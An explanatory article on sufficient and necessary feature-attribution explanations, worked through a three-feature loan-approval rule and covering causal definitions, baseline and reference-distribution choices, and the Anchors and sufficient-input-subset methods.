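# Sufficient and Necessary Explanations in Feature Attribution, and What Each Lets a User Trust

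## What makes a feature sufficient or necessary for a prediction

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a loan application "approve" or "refuse", or a film review "positive" or "negative". Features are the parts of the input, such as an applicant's income, a word in a review or a pixel in a photograph. A feature attribution either gives each feature a score for the prediction or selects a set of features. The best-known methods include LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one input, and SHAP, which estimates each feature's average effect on the output (its Shapley value). People use such explanations to debug models, discover unintended bias and advise those who received an unfavourable decision,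 according to Mothilal and Tan (2020) in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*.

A bank customer who reads that income was the most important feature in a loan approval could take this to mean that the bank would have approved the loan at that income whatever else the form contained, or that it would have refused the loan if the income had been different and everything else the same. Either claim can be true without the other. Features are sufficient for a prediction if holding them at their actual values preserves the prediction while the other features vary. They are necessary if changing them, with the others held fixed, changes the prediction. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) connect sufficiency with the question "Why did I get the loan?" and necessity with "Why didn't I get the loan?", where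 the person wants to know what prevented a different outcome.

### A loan rule with three features

Suppose a lender's model takes three features, each 1 (present) or 0 (absent): a regular income, savings, and a guarantor who will repay if the borrower does not. This gives eight possible applications. The model computes 4 × income + savings + guarantor and approves the loan if the total is at least 5. An applicant with all three features has a total of 6 and gets the loan.

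| Income | Savings | Guarantor | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | approve (the applicant) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

Income is necessary because without it the applicant's total falls to 2 and the model refuses. It is not sufficient, because an applicant with only an income has a total of 4, which is too low. Income and savings together are sufficient because they bring the total to at least 5, with or without a guarantor. Savings alone are neither sufficient nor necessary. The model refuses two of the four possible applicants with savings, and it would still approve this applicant without them, at a total of 5.

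Mothilal and Tan use the same rule divided by ten, with weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, and point out that no single feature in it is sufficient for approval. The weights show only that income counts four times as much as savings. Whether income is sufficient by itself also depends on the threshold, and whether savings matter depends on whether the applicant has a guarantor.

### Minimal sets

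The definitions can be made exact. Let v be the input and S a set of its features. S is sufficient if *every* input that agrees with v on S gets the same prediction as v. S is necessary if *at least one* input that agrees with v on all the features outside S gets a different prediction. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, give both definitions in this form. Names vary across the literature: a minimal sufficient set also goes by "abductive explanation", "prime implicant explanation" or "sufficient reason", and a minimal necessary set by "contrastive explanation" or "necessary reason". (Researchers have given "necessary" other formal senses too.)

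The difference between "every" and "at least one" is easy to overlook when features are 0 or 1, since each then has only one alternative value. It matters for a feature such as income in euros, which has many. Someone whose income was necessary for the approval knows that some other income would have led to a refusal, but not how different that income would have to be. A 5% drop may change nothing, and a refusal may require a drop of 50%.

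Neither definition is much use without a further condition. The whole application is sufficient for its own approval, because fixing all three features leaves nothing to vary. It is also necessary, because some combination of values for the three features gets a refusal. The same holds for any classifier that does not give every input the same answer. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, and adding one to a necessary set leaves it necessary, so both kinds of set can include irrelevant features. Requiring the set to be minimal excludes them. A sufficient or necessary set is minimal if it loses that property when any one of its features is removed.

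The whole input is always sufficient for a loan form with three boxes, but not always for inputs that can grow. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) treats cases such as molecules, where an explanation is part of a graph and one graph can sit inside a larger one. If a larger input contains everything in the original but belongs to another class, even the entire original is not sufficient.

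For the applicant with all three features, the minimal sets are:

- minimal sufficient sets: {income, savings} and {income, guarantor};
- minimal necessary sets: {income} and {savings, guarantor}.

The pair {savings, guarantor} is a necessary set because removing both features leaves a total of 4, and the model refuses the application. Removing only one of them would not change the approval. Minimal does not mean smallest, since {income} has one member and {savings, guarantor} has two, yet both are minimal because neither set would still be necessary if a feature were dropped from it.

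A prediction can therefore have several correct explanations. One loan officer might say that an application succeeded because of income and savings, and another might say income and a guarantor. Both would be right, because either pair is enough for approval. A customer who hears only the first explanation could easily conclude, wrongly, that the savings were necessary, because a single minimal sufficient set doesn't show whether another exists.

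The full lists are more informative because each determines the other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved that the minimal necessary sets are exactly the minimal *hitting sets* of the minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa. A hitting set shares at least one feature with every set in a collection. If a set of features misses some sufficient set entirely, changing those features leaves the sufficient set untouched, so the prediction stays the same and the features are not necessary. If the set hits every sufficient set, the features outside it contain no sufficient set, so holding them fixed does not guarantee the prediction, and some change to the features inside will overturn it. In the loan example, {income} hits both {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}, while {savings, guarantor} shares savings with the first and guarantor with the second. A single feature is therefore necessary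 by itself precisely when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set.

Whether a feature is sufficient or necessary depends on the prediction being explained. Suppose the model refuses a second applicant, who has an income but no savings and no guarantor, with a total of 4. The only minimal sufficient set for that refusal is {savings, guarantor}, meaning the absence of both. The minimal necessary sets are {savings} and {guarantor}, since gaining either would bring the total to 5. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva work through a three-feature example with the same pattern. Under the same model, savings were neither sufficient nor necessary for the first applicant's prediction but are necessary by themselves for the second's.

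### Conditions in logic and causes

"Necessary" and "sufficient" are also terms of logic, where A is a necessary condition of B exactly when B is a sufficient condition of A. If everyone the model approves has an income, then having an income is a necessary condition of approval, and approval is a sufficient condition of having an income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* calls this mirroring part of the "standard theory" found in many logic textbooks. It works well for inference, since anyone who sees the approval letter may conclude that the applicant has an income.

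This account fails to describe what depends on what, since the approval did not give the applicant an income. In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that someone opened a locked door without force is evidence that they used the key, but the door opened because they used the key. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) applies this point to explanations of classifiers, noting that x being a necessary cause of y does not imply that y is a sufficient cause of x. An attribution is supposed to show how the output depends on the input, so the causal notions of necessity and sufficiency are the relevant ones. There are several of these, and they classify the applicant's savings differently.

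The philosopher J. L. Mackie considered a house fire that experts trace to a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one, and it was not sufficient, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, called such a factor an INUS condition, an Insufficient but Necessary part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition. Savings are an INUS condition for the approval because they are not enough alone, but {income, savings} is enough, would not be enough without them, and is not the only set that is enough. Mackie added that when people say "A caused P", they often also imply that no other sufficient condition, one without A in it, was present at the time. On that fuller reading, income caused the approval but savings did not, because this applicant also had income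 with a guarantor, which was sufficient without savings.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl put both ideas in terms of probability. Let X = 1 mean that the feature is present and Y = 1 that the model approves, and let Y(X = 0) stand for the decision the model would have made had the feature been absent. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the feature, given that both did in fact occur:

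PN = P[ Y(X = 0) = 0, given X = 1 and Y = 1 ].

The *probability of sufficiency* starts from cases where both are absent, and is the probability that adding the feature would produce the outcome:

PS = P[ Y(X = 1) = 1, given X = 0 and Y = 0 ].

If all eight loan applications are equally common, income has PN = 1, because every approved applicant would be rejected without it, and PS = 3/4, because three of the four applicants without an income would be approved if they had one. For savings, PN is 1/2 and PS is 1/3. Tian and Pearl also define a joint measure, the probability that the outcome would occur with the feature but not without it. It is 3/4 for income and 1/4 for savings.

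Pearl illustrates why both numbers are needed with a fire that breaks out after someone strikes a match. The fire needed both the match and oxygen, so the two are equally necessary. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) shows that they differ greatly in sufficiency. Striking a match in an ordinary room will almost certainly start a fire because oxygen is already there, whereas adding oxygen will start one only in the rare case that someone is striking a match, which is why people name the match as the cause. Relying on sufficiency alone can also mislead. Pearl's earlier paper, *Probabilities of causation*, gives the example of a gunman who kills someone from 1000 meters away. The shot caused the death even though its sufficiency is low, since shots from that distance seldom hit.

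Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, begins with the "but-for" test that lawyers use, under which A is a cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. The test fails when something else would have brought about B anyway. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown, yet her throw still seems to be the cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) therefore defines an *actual cause* by three conditions: the candidate and the outcome both occurred; changing the candidate would have prevented the outcome, if necessary with some other facts held as they actually were; and the candidate contains nothing superfluous. Suzy's throw is a cause under this definition because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the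 bottle would not have broken without her throw. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) summarizes the idea as A being a but-for cause of B, conditional on some appropriate C.

The loan rule has nothing comparable to freeze, since the features do not affect one another and nothing lies between them and the total. The sets that meet Halpern's conditions are therefore exactly the minimal necessary sets. Income is one cause of the approval. Savings and guarantor together are another, and each is only part of that cause. Halpern likewise treats lightning and a dropped match as parts of one cause of a forest fire that either would have started alone. The original definition by Halpern and Pearl was more permissive. It allowed one to suppose there was no guarantor and then test whether the approval depended on the savings, which makes savings an actual cause in their own right. Mothilal and Tan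 adopt this definition, so they count all three features as actual causes of the approval.

I see no way to tell from the loan example which verdict on savings is correct. Halpern similarly says that we can show a definition of causation is useful, but hardly that it is right.

In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) places actual causes between sufficient explanations and counterfactual ones, and warns that an actual cause may not identify any action that would have ensured a different output. For example, an applicant who learns that savings were part of the cause of a loan being approved cannot infer that the loan would have been refused without them.

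### Sufficient or necessary to a degree

With hundreds of features, small sets that guarantee a prediction are rare. Mothilal and Tan consider the strict conditions impractical to meet for most realistic models, and replace them with two shares. The first, β, is the share of cases in which the prediction holds when the chosen features keep their values and the rest vary. Among cases that have both the chosen feature values and the prediction, the second, α, is the share in which those values are a cause of the prediction. The value of α depends on what counts as a cause. For savings, it is 1/2 if only but-for causes count, and 1 if actual causes in the original, permissive sense count.

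Watson and colleagues define a different pair of measures. Their probability of sufficiency is how often cases with the features get the prediction, and their probability of necessity is how often cases with the prediction have the features. They compare these to precision, the share of a search's results that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant items that the search finds. The table gives the values for the loan rule, again with all eight applications equally common.

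| Features | Approved when these stay and the rest vary | Refused when approved applicants lose all of these | Approved applicants who have all of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Savings | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Income and savings | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Savings and guarantor | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |

The middle column of shares is Pearl's probability of necessity, extended to sets, and the last column is necessity as Watson and colleagues define it. In strict logic, the ideas behind them ("no approval without the feature" and "every approval has the feature") are equivalent. The shares can differ, though, most visibly for savings and guarantor. Every approved applicant who has both would be rejected if they lost both, but only one in three approved applicants has both. A reader told that a set of features is "highly necessary" needs to know which share was measured.

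The threshold for sufficiency also changes which sets are minimal. At 70 per cent, income is sufficient alone, with a sufficiency of 3/4, so savings are unnecessary and {income, savings} is no longer minimal. At 100 per cent, income is sufficient only in combination with another feature.

Recent work applies these measures beyond loan forms. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) applies Pearl's probabilities to selected stretches of a time series. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests the features that language models cite to explain their own decisions. In one task, the model recommends a financial advisor for a client described by 18 features. The test keeps one feature and marks the other 17 as unknown, but leaves the list of candidate advisors in place, so a feature's sufficiency is relative to that list.

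Every such share depends on how the other features are distributed. Suppose the lender's rule stays the same, but only one applicant in ten has savings and one in ten has a guarantor, independently of each other and of income. Keeping income while the rest vary now leads to approval in 19 per cent of cases, down from 75. The probability that savings were necessary, for an approved applicant who has them, rises from 1/2 to 9/10, because few applicants have a guarantor to make up for the loss of savings.

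## Choosing what stands in for a removed feature

The lender's model adds up three numbers, so someone has to enter a value for savings even to test what the model would do "without" it. Image classifiers likewise need a value for every pixel. Whether a set of features is sufficient therefore depends on what replaces the other features, and whether it is necessary depends on what replaces the set itself. The distribution of replacement values is called the *reference distribution*, and a single fixed replacement is called a *baseline*.

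*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) builds both notions on one quantity, the *average restricted prediction*. For a model f, an input x and a set S of features to keep, it is

f_S(x) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

where x_S holds the features in S at their actual values, X_rest is a random draw of all the others from the reference distribution, and E is the average over such draws. To estimate it, one copies the input, overwrites the features outside S with one draw, runs the model, and averages the output over many repetitions. If the model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the result is the share of approvals.

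S is then sufficient, to within a tolerance ε, if f_S(x) differs from the original output f(x) by at most ε. S is necessary if removing it brings the average output to within ε of f_∅, the average when stand-ins replace every feature. A changed prediction is not enough, because the average output must return to what the model gives with no information about the applicant. If all eight loan applications are equally common, f_∅ is 3/8. Removing income from the applicant who has all three features gives an average of 1/2, and removing savings and guarantor gives 3/4. At a tolerance of 1/8, income is necessary and the pair {savings, guarantor} is not, although the pair was necessary in the strict sense.

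### How the choice changes the verdict

Suppose half of all applicants have an income, half have savings and half have a guarantor. Nine in ten applicants with an income also have savings, compared with one in ten of those without an income. Having a guarantor is unrelated to either. The table shows how often the model approves the applicant who has all three features when stand-ins replace some of them.

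| Stand-ins | Income kept, the rest replaced | Income replaced, the rest kept |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0% | 0% |
| All ones | 100% | 100% |
| Draws independent of the kept features | 75% | 50% |
| Draws conditional on the kept features | 95% | 90% |
| Draws from a causal model in which income leads to savings | 95% | 50% |

When savings and guarantor are both set to zero, there is only one case to check, and income alone does not keep the approval. If they are drawn independently instead, income alone keeps it in 3 of 4 cases. Only the replacement values change, since the model and the applicant are the same throughout. Similarly, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) recovers several existing kinds of attribution from one framework by changing only the reference measure.

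A fixed baseline takes only one run of the model, and anyone can reproduce the result. But it is hard to find a value that carries no information. A zero in the savings box, for example, means "no savings", which counts against the applicant. A baseline also hides the effect of any feature that already has the baseline value. Replacing this applicant's features with the all-ones row changes nothing, so even the empty set looks sufficient. Similarly, with a black baseline, users can't tell whether a photograph's black pixels mattered.

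Averages and special tokens are no safer as replacements. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, a classifier that detects bleeding in brain scans gives the mean scan a score of about 0.64. Masking every bleed in one patient's scan lowered the output to that level, so the masked regions were necessary by the definition above, even though the score still favoured bleeding. Watson and colleagues found that their film-review model classified the standard "unknown word" token alone as positive, so they used the word "plate" as the replacement when studying a positive prediction.

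Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite an experiment with integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the input. In that experiment, switching from a zero baseline to a mean baseline could reverse the sign of most features' scores. They consider this a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the scores as if no other baseline were possible.

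Independent draws take the missing values from other cases in the data, regardless of the values of the kept features. They are easy to produce. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use them by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). With these draws, a feature the model doesn't use cannot gain any importance. But the draws can combine one person's weight with another's body-mass index and so describe somebody who could not exist.

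Conditional draws avoid such combinations by using only values that plausibly accompany the kept features. This requires estimating how the features depend on one another for every possible set of kept features, and 20 features have more than a million such sets. Researchers usually simplify, for example by assuming a normal distribution. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) uses independent draws by default and offers a rough conditional alternative that samples from the training cases most similar to the one being explained.

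Draws from a causal model set the values of the kept features, which then influence only the removed features that they cause. In the table's last row, giving someone an income makes savings likely, but giving them savings does not make an income more likely. This matters most for recourse, where a person who changes one thing may change others with it. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) represents such effects as arrows between features and counts both direct and indirect influence. This requires knowing where the arrows go, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends independent and conditional draws as more practical. Many papers call independent draws "interventional", while Watson and colleagues use that word for draws from a causal model. In the loan example, independent draws give 75 per cent and draws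 from a causal model give 95 per cent.

In text, a word borrowed from another sentence rarely fits, so some researchers use a generative language model to produce the replacement. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) did this for hate-speech classifiers in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. They note that BERT, a widely used language model, predicts a hidden word correctly about half the time, so the model often replaces a predictable word with itself, making it look unimportant.

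Another option is a worst-case test, which needs no distribution. The kept features are sufficient if the prediction stays the same under every change to the others within some radius. If the radius is one box on the loan form, income is sufficient, because the prediction stays the same when this applicant loses either savings or the guarantor. Losing both changes the prediction, so income is not sufficient with a radius of two boxes. An unlimited radius gives the strict definition of sufficiency. The worst-case test gives a guarantee that an average cannot, but features can fail it because of a single combination of values that never occurs in practice.

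### Strange inputs

When replacing a feature with a stand-in changes the output, the model may have relied on that feature. The new input may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the output means little. This is the *out-of-distribution problem*. For example, adding thousands of grey dots to a photograph makes it unusual, regardless of what they cover.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took an image classifier that was right on 76.68 per cent of ordinary test photographs and replaced a random 90 per cent of each photograph's pixels with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New models trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs,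 and most of the drop in accuracy came from the original model's unfamiliarity with altered images.

In a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", an attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, then trains and tests new models on the altered images. The better the ranking, the further the new models' accuracy should fall. Three common methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking. Only two variants that combine many noisy estimates clearly beat it.

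Retraining takes computing time, and it also produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model reads only one of them. A model retrained without that feature can learn to use the other and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend removing features in increasing amounts, so that a sharp drop in accuracy shows when the last copy of the information is gone.

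Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, also object to the original diagnosis. They argue that when a particular trained model's confidence falls after its features are replaced, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. Their concern is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. For example, a classifier might be trained to label single words as positive or negative, and its prediction explained by replacing the word with a mask token that never appeared in that training. The word's importance then depends on a score for the mask that the training data did nothing to determine.

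Their remedy was to train the model from the start on text with words removed. For each training example, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5 to 50 per cent of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on text with words removed rose by up to 22.9 points.

The training also changed how good explanations appeared to be. On one dataset of yes-or-no questions, a random search looked for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Removing the words it found lowered confidence by 56 points with ordinary training and by 32 with the new training. Much of the words' apparent necessity came from the model being unused to missing words. Hase and colleagues recommend the new training even though it makes the scores look worse.

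For models without such training, they compared five ways of removing words. Mask tokens and blocking the model's attention to the removed words reduced accuracy the least. Averaging over replacements written by a language model often gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. They treat lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are less familiar to the model, but a fluent replacement can also lower accuracy by changing what a sentence means, so this result doesn't settle whether the written replacements are unfamiliar.

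### Removals that a model has learned to handle

Later work found that scores on retraining tests can depend on things other than the quality of the explanation. A retrained model can sometimes recognise the class from the shape of the removed regions. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a successor test, ROAD, which therefore fills in those regions instead of retraining the model.

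Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the removed region affects the ROAR score even when the choice of pixels has nothing to do with the model. They removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs. Accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 28 per cent when they formed one random rectangle, so ROAR would rate the rectangle as a much better explanation. They then blurred the output of real attribution methods. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet ROAR scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons and ROAD scores in 78 of 81.

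In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, so the training doesn't depend on any attribution method's choices. They remove parts only up to a set fraction during fine-tuning, and never exceed that fraction during the test. To check the procedure, they made an attribution method progressively worse by adding noise, so they knew the correct ranking of the versions. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier measures did. The copy is still a different model from the original, though it needs fine-tuning only once for all the methods being compared.

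Some recent models need no copy. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to reconstruct texts in which a random share of the words, from none to all, had been hidden. Masked text is therefore ordinary input for this model, and a word's importance is the change in the output when a mask replaces it. Madsen and colleagues call an attribution *valid* only if training covered the kinds of change to the input that define it. The model's average benchmark performance was within about 10 per cent of that of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This approach does not help explain an existing model that cannot be retrained.

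The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and make the altered input less unusual. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) covers parts of an image with noise computed for that image. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* regenerates the input without the content being tested, then deletes an equal amount at random to check whether deletion itself causes the change in the model's output.

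Training on removals also affects what a mask stands for. A classifier that has to predict the label from the remaining features will learn how they relate to the missing ones. If nearly everyone with an income has savings, the classifier will tend to treat a masked savings box as a probable yes for someone with an income. The effect is much like drawing the missing value conditional on the remaining features.

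### Correlated features

If features are independent, independent and conditional draws give the same averages. When features are correlated, the averages can differ, even for a feature that the model never uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example in which a model receives two features, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first. Suppose the second matches the first nine times out of ten, and both are 1 in the case to be explained. If we keep only the second feature and draw the first independently, the average output is 0.5, the same as if we had kept nothing. If we draw the first conditionally, the average is 0.9, which makes the second feature 90 per cent sufficient by that measure, although the output does not depend on it.

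The effect on necessity is the opposite. In the loan table, the model approves 90 per cent of cases after conditional draws replace the applicant's income, because people with savings usually have an income. Income then seems hardly necessary, although this applicant would be refused without it.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that each kind of draw has its use. In one experiment they trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, once with independent draws and once with conditional ones. They then reset the top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the ranking from independent draws. This test somewhat favours independent draws, since it changes each feature without changing the others that usually vary with it.

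A second experiment simulated patients' responses to a drug as the sum of 40 genes' activity plus noise, and fitted a model to all 1,000 genes in the data. The ranking from conditional draws found more of the 40. The model had picked some genes from correlated groups and ignored others, and conditional draws gave the ignored genes some of the credit. That would be useful to a biologist looking for genes to test, but not to an applicant asking what the lender's model responds to.

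Auditors may have reason to use both kinds of draw. Conditional draws can give importance to a protected characteristic that the model never receives, if other features act as proxies for it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites redlining, in which lenders discriminate by neighbourhood, as the classic case. Such a score shows that the output can be predicted from the characteristic, but it doesn't identify the feature through which the model produces the difference.

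Sarpong and Commey recommend independent draws as the default for models of tabular data, with conditional draws as a supplement where features are correlated for structural reasons. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* describes the choice as "not a settled matter". Independent draws seem the better starting point for a claim about what a particular model depends on, provided someone checks how the model handles the unrealistic combinations they produce.

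### What an explanation should state

Two items in Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for attribution studies concern stand-ins for removed features. A study should give the baseline or the reference distribution, including the number of draws, and state whether the draws depend on the kept features. It should also identify any causal or generative model used in the explanation and give the radius for any worst-case claim. Readers also need to know whether the model being explained was trained on inputs altered in this way. The number of draws matters because the result is an estimate. With 100 draws, the estimate of a true share of 75 per cent will typically be about four percentage points too high or too low.

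The statement "Income is 75 per cent sufficient for this approval" meets none of these requirements. An outsider with access to the model could check a longer statement: "We kept the applicant's income and drew savings and guarantor independently from past applicants, half of whom had savings and half of whom had a guarantor. The model approved 75 per cent of 10,000 applications altered this way."

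## Finding a sufficient explanation

Estimating the sufficiency of a given set of features takes at most a few thousand runs of the model. Finding a good set is harder, because an input with 30 features has more than a billion possible sets, and most methods test only a small fraction of them. The methods differ in what they guarantee. Anchors estimates sufficiency from samples, the sufficient input subsets method finds sets that pass a test on one masked input, and verifiers prove sufficiency for every input in a stated range.

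### If-then rules

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed explaining a prediction with an if-then rule. The rule lists conditions that the input meets, and it is an *anchor* if the model gives the same prediction to nearly all other inputs that meet them. For a model that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad, one anchor for a bad loan was a credit score of at most 649. An anchor for a good loan was a score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. The conditions show which other applicants the explanation applies to.

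Two quantities describe a rule A for a model f and an input x:

prec(A) = P[ f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A ]

cov(A) = P[ z meets A ]

Here z is a random altered input. Precision is the share of cases in which the prediction holds, and so measures sufficiency. Coverage is the share of inputs to which the rule applies. The user chooses a threshold τ for precision and a tolerated risk δ of missing it. The aim is to find the rule with the widest coverage among those for which

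P[ prec(A) ≥ τ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose again that all eight loan applications are equally common. At a precision threshold of 0.95, the explanation for the applicant with all three features is either income with savings or income with a guarantor, since both rules have precision 1 and coverage 1/4. At a threshold of 0.7, the explanation is income alone, which has precision 3/4 and coverage 1/2.

The search builds rules from the bottom up:

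1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Make new candidates by adding one condition to each current rule.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by drawing altered inputs that meet it and running the model on them.
4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest precision and return to step 2.
5. Among the rules that reach the threshold, return the one with the widest coverage.

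Adding a condition to a rule can never increase its coverage, so the search discards any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far.

Giving every candidate the same number of samples in step 3 would waste many runs of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues instead treat the step as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, like a gambler choosing which slot machine to try next. In the simplest version, which keeps only one rule, each round draws one more sample for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and one for the rival that could still be better. Sampling stops when the rival's highest plausible precision is no more than 0.1 above the leader's lowest. Each explanation in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

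Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular datasets, with three kinds of model for each and a precision threshold of 0.95. Average precision on new cases ranged from 93.4 to 99.7 per cent, and was below 95 in two of the nine combinations. By comparison, simulated users who applied a LIME explanation of one case to all the others predicted the model's output correctly 66 to 81 per cent of the time. However, anchors covered few cases, with average coverage ranging from 1.1 to 28.6 per cent.

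Individual rules can fail even when the average is high. Watson and colleagues generated one anchor for each of 100 applicants in a German credit dataset, and 14 of the rules fell short of the 0.9 threshold. They used the default setting, which allows a 10 per cent risk of missing the threshold. If each rule had exactly that risk, 14 or more would miss about one time in eight, so the result doesn't clearly contradict the guarantee. But a lender who issued a thousand such explanations could expect up to about a hundred to fall short, and wouldn't know which. Testing each finished rule on fresh samples would catch most of the bad ones.

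Anchors can also be long. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a model gave a married blue-collar worker a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000. Almost any change to the input would have reversed this prediction, and the anchor needed nine of the twelve features. The length can depend on what stands in for the missing features. For one seven-word film review, Watson and colleagues report an anchor with six of the words. When they instead replaced the missing words with the "unknown word" token, either "choose" or "even" alone was enough to keep the prediction negative.

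### Masking features one at a time

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for a small set of features that keeps the model confident when a fixed mask hides everything else. They call it a *sufficient input subset*. Formally, f(x_S) ≥ τ, where f is the model's confidence in the prediction and x_S is the input with every feature outside S masked. The mask is usually the feature's average value in the data. The procedure has four steps:

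1. Try masking each remaining feature in turn, and mask the one that costs the least confidence.
2. Repeat until every feature is masked, and record the order.
3. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until confidence reaches the threshold. The restored features are the first sufficient input subset.
4. Mask that set and start again with the other features. Stop when they can no longer reach the threshold together.

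Step 2 continues even after confidence drops below the threshold, because it may rise again as more features disappear.

Removing any single feature from a set found this way lowers the model's confidence below the threshold. A smaller sufficient set could still exist inside that set, because adding a feature can lower confidence when the mask is fixed. Carter and colleagues also prove that masking all the sets together lowers confidence below the threshold, unless the sets make up the whole input. The sets are therefore jointly necessary for the decision, at least with that mask.

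The choice of mask can change which features appear sufficient, as the lender's rule shows. Let the total stand for confidence, with a threshold of 5. If the mask is zero, masking savings lowers the total to 5, masking the guarantor next lowers it to 4, and masking income lowers it to 0. Restoring income brings the total back to 4 and restoring the guarantor brings it to 5, so the sufficient set is {income, guarantor}. Half the applicants have each feature, so if the mask is the average, masked savings and a masked guarantor each count as 0.5. Income alone then reaches 4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5 and appears sufficient, although the model would refuse a real applicant with only an income.

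Carter and colleagues prefer averages because masking with zeros affected predictions more in their tests. They also found that averages and random draws changed predictions by about the same amount. This needs checking for each model because an average can be an impossible value. In the loan rule, for example, an applicant either has a guarantor or doesn't, but the average could be one half.

Step 4 finds separate pieces of evidence. In one beer review, the procedure found three groups of words, each enough for a confident positive prediction about the beer's aroma. However, the sets can't overlap. After the procedure finds {income, guarantor}, it masks income, so it can never find {income, savings}.

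The number of model runs needed to find each set grows with the square of the number of features. An image of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 525,000 runs, and one of 299 by 299 pixels would take about four billion. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduces a faster version that ranks all the pixels at once by how sensitive the output is to masking them, then masks many at a time. The resulting sets are still sufficient but may be larger than those from the full procedure. The paper uses this version to show that image classifiers can make confident predictions from scattered pixels that mean nothing to people.

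Other methods avoid the step-by-step search. Some train a second neural network to select the features, which makes each explanation fast but adds another model that can be wrong. Others, used for images, gradually adjust a *preservation mask* to hide as much of the picture as possible while keeping the class score high. In either case, testing the final set shows whether it is sufficient for the stand-in used, but not whether a smaller set would be.

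### Proving that a set is sufficient

Sampling can't establish sufficiency in the strict sense, because it may miss an exception. To establish it, researchers can use a *verifier*, a program that proves statements about all inputs in a given range. They usually call the resulting minimal sets of features abductive explanations.

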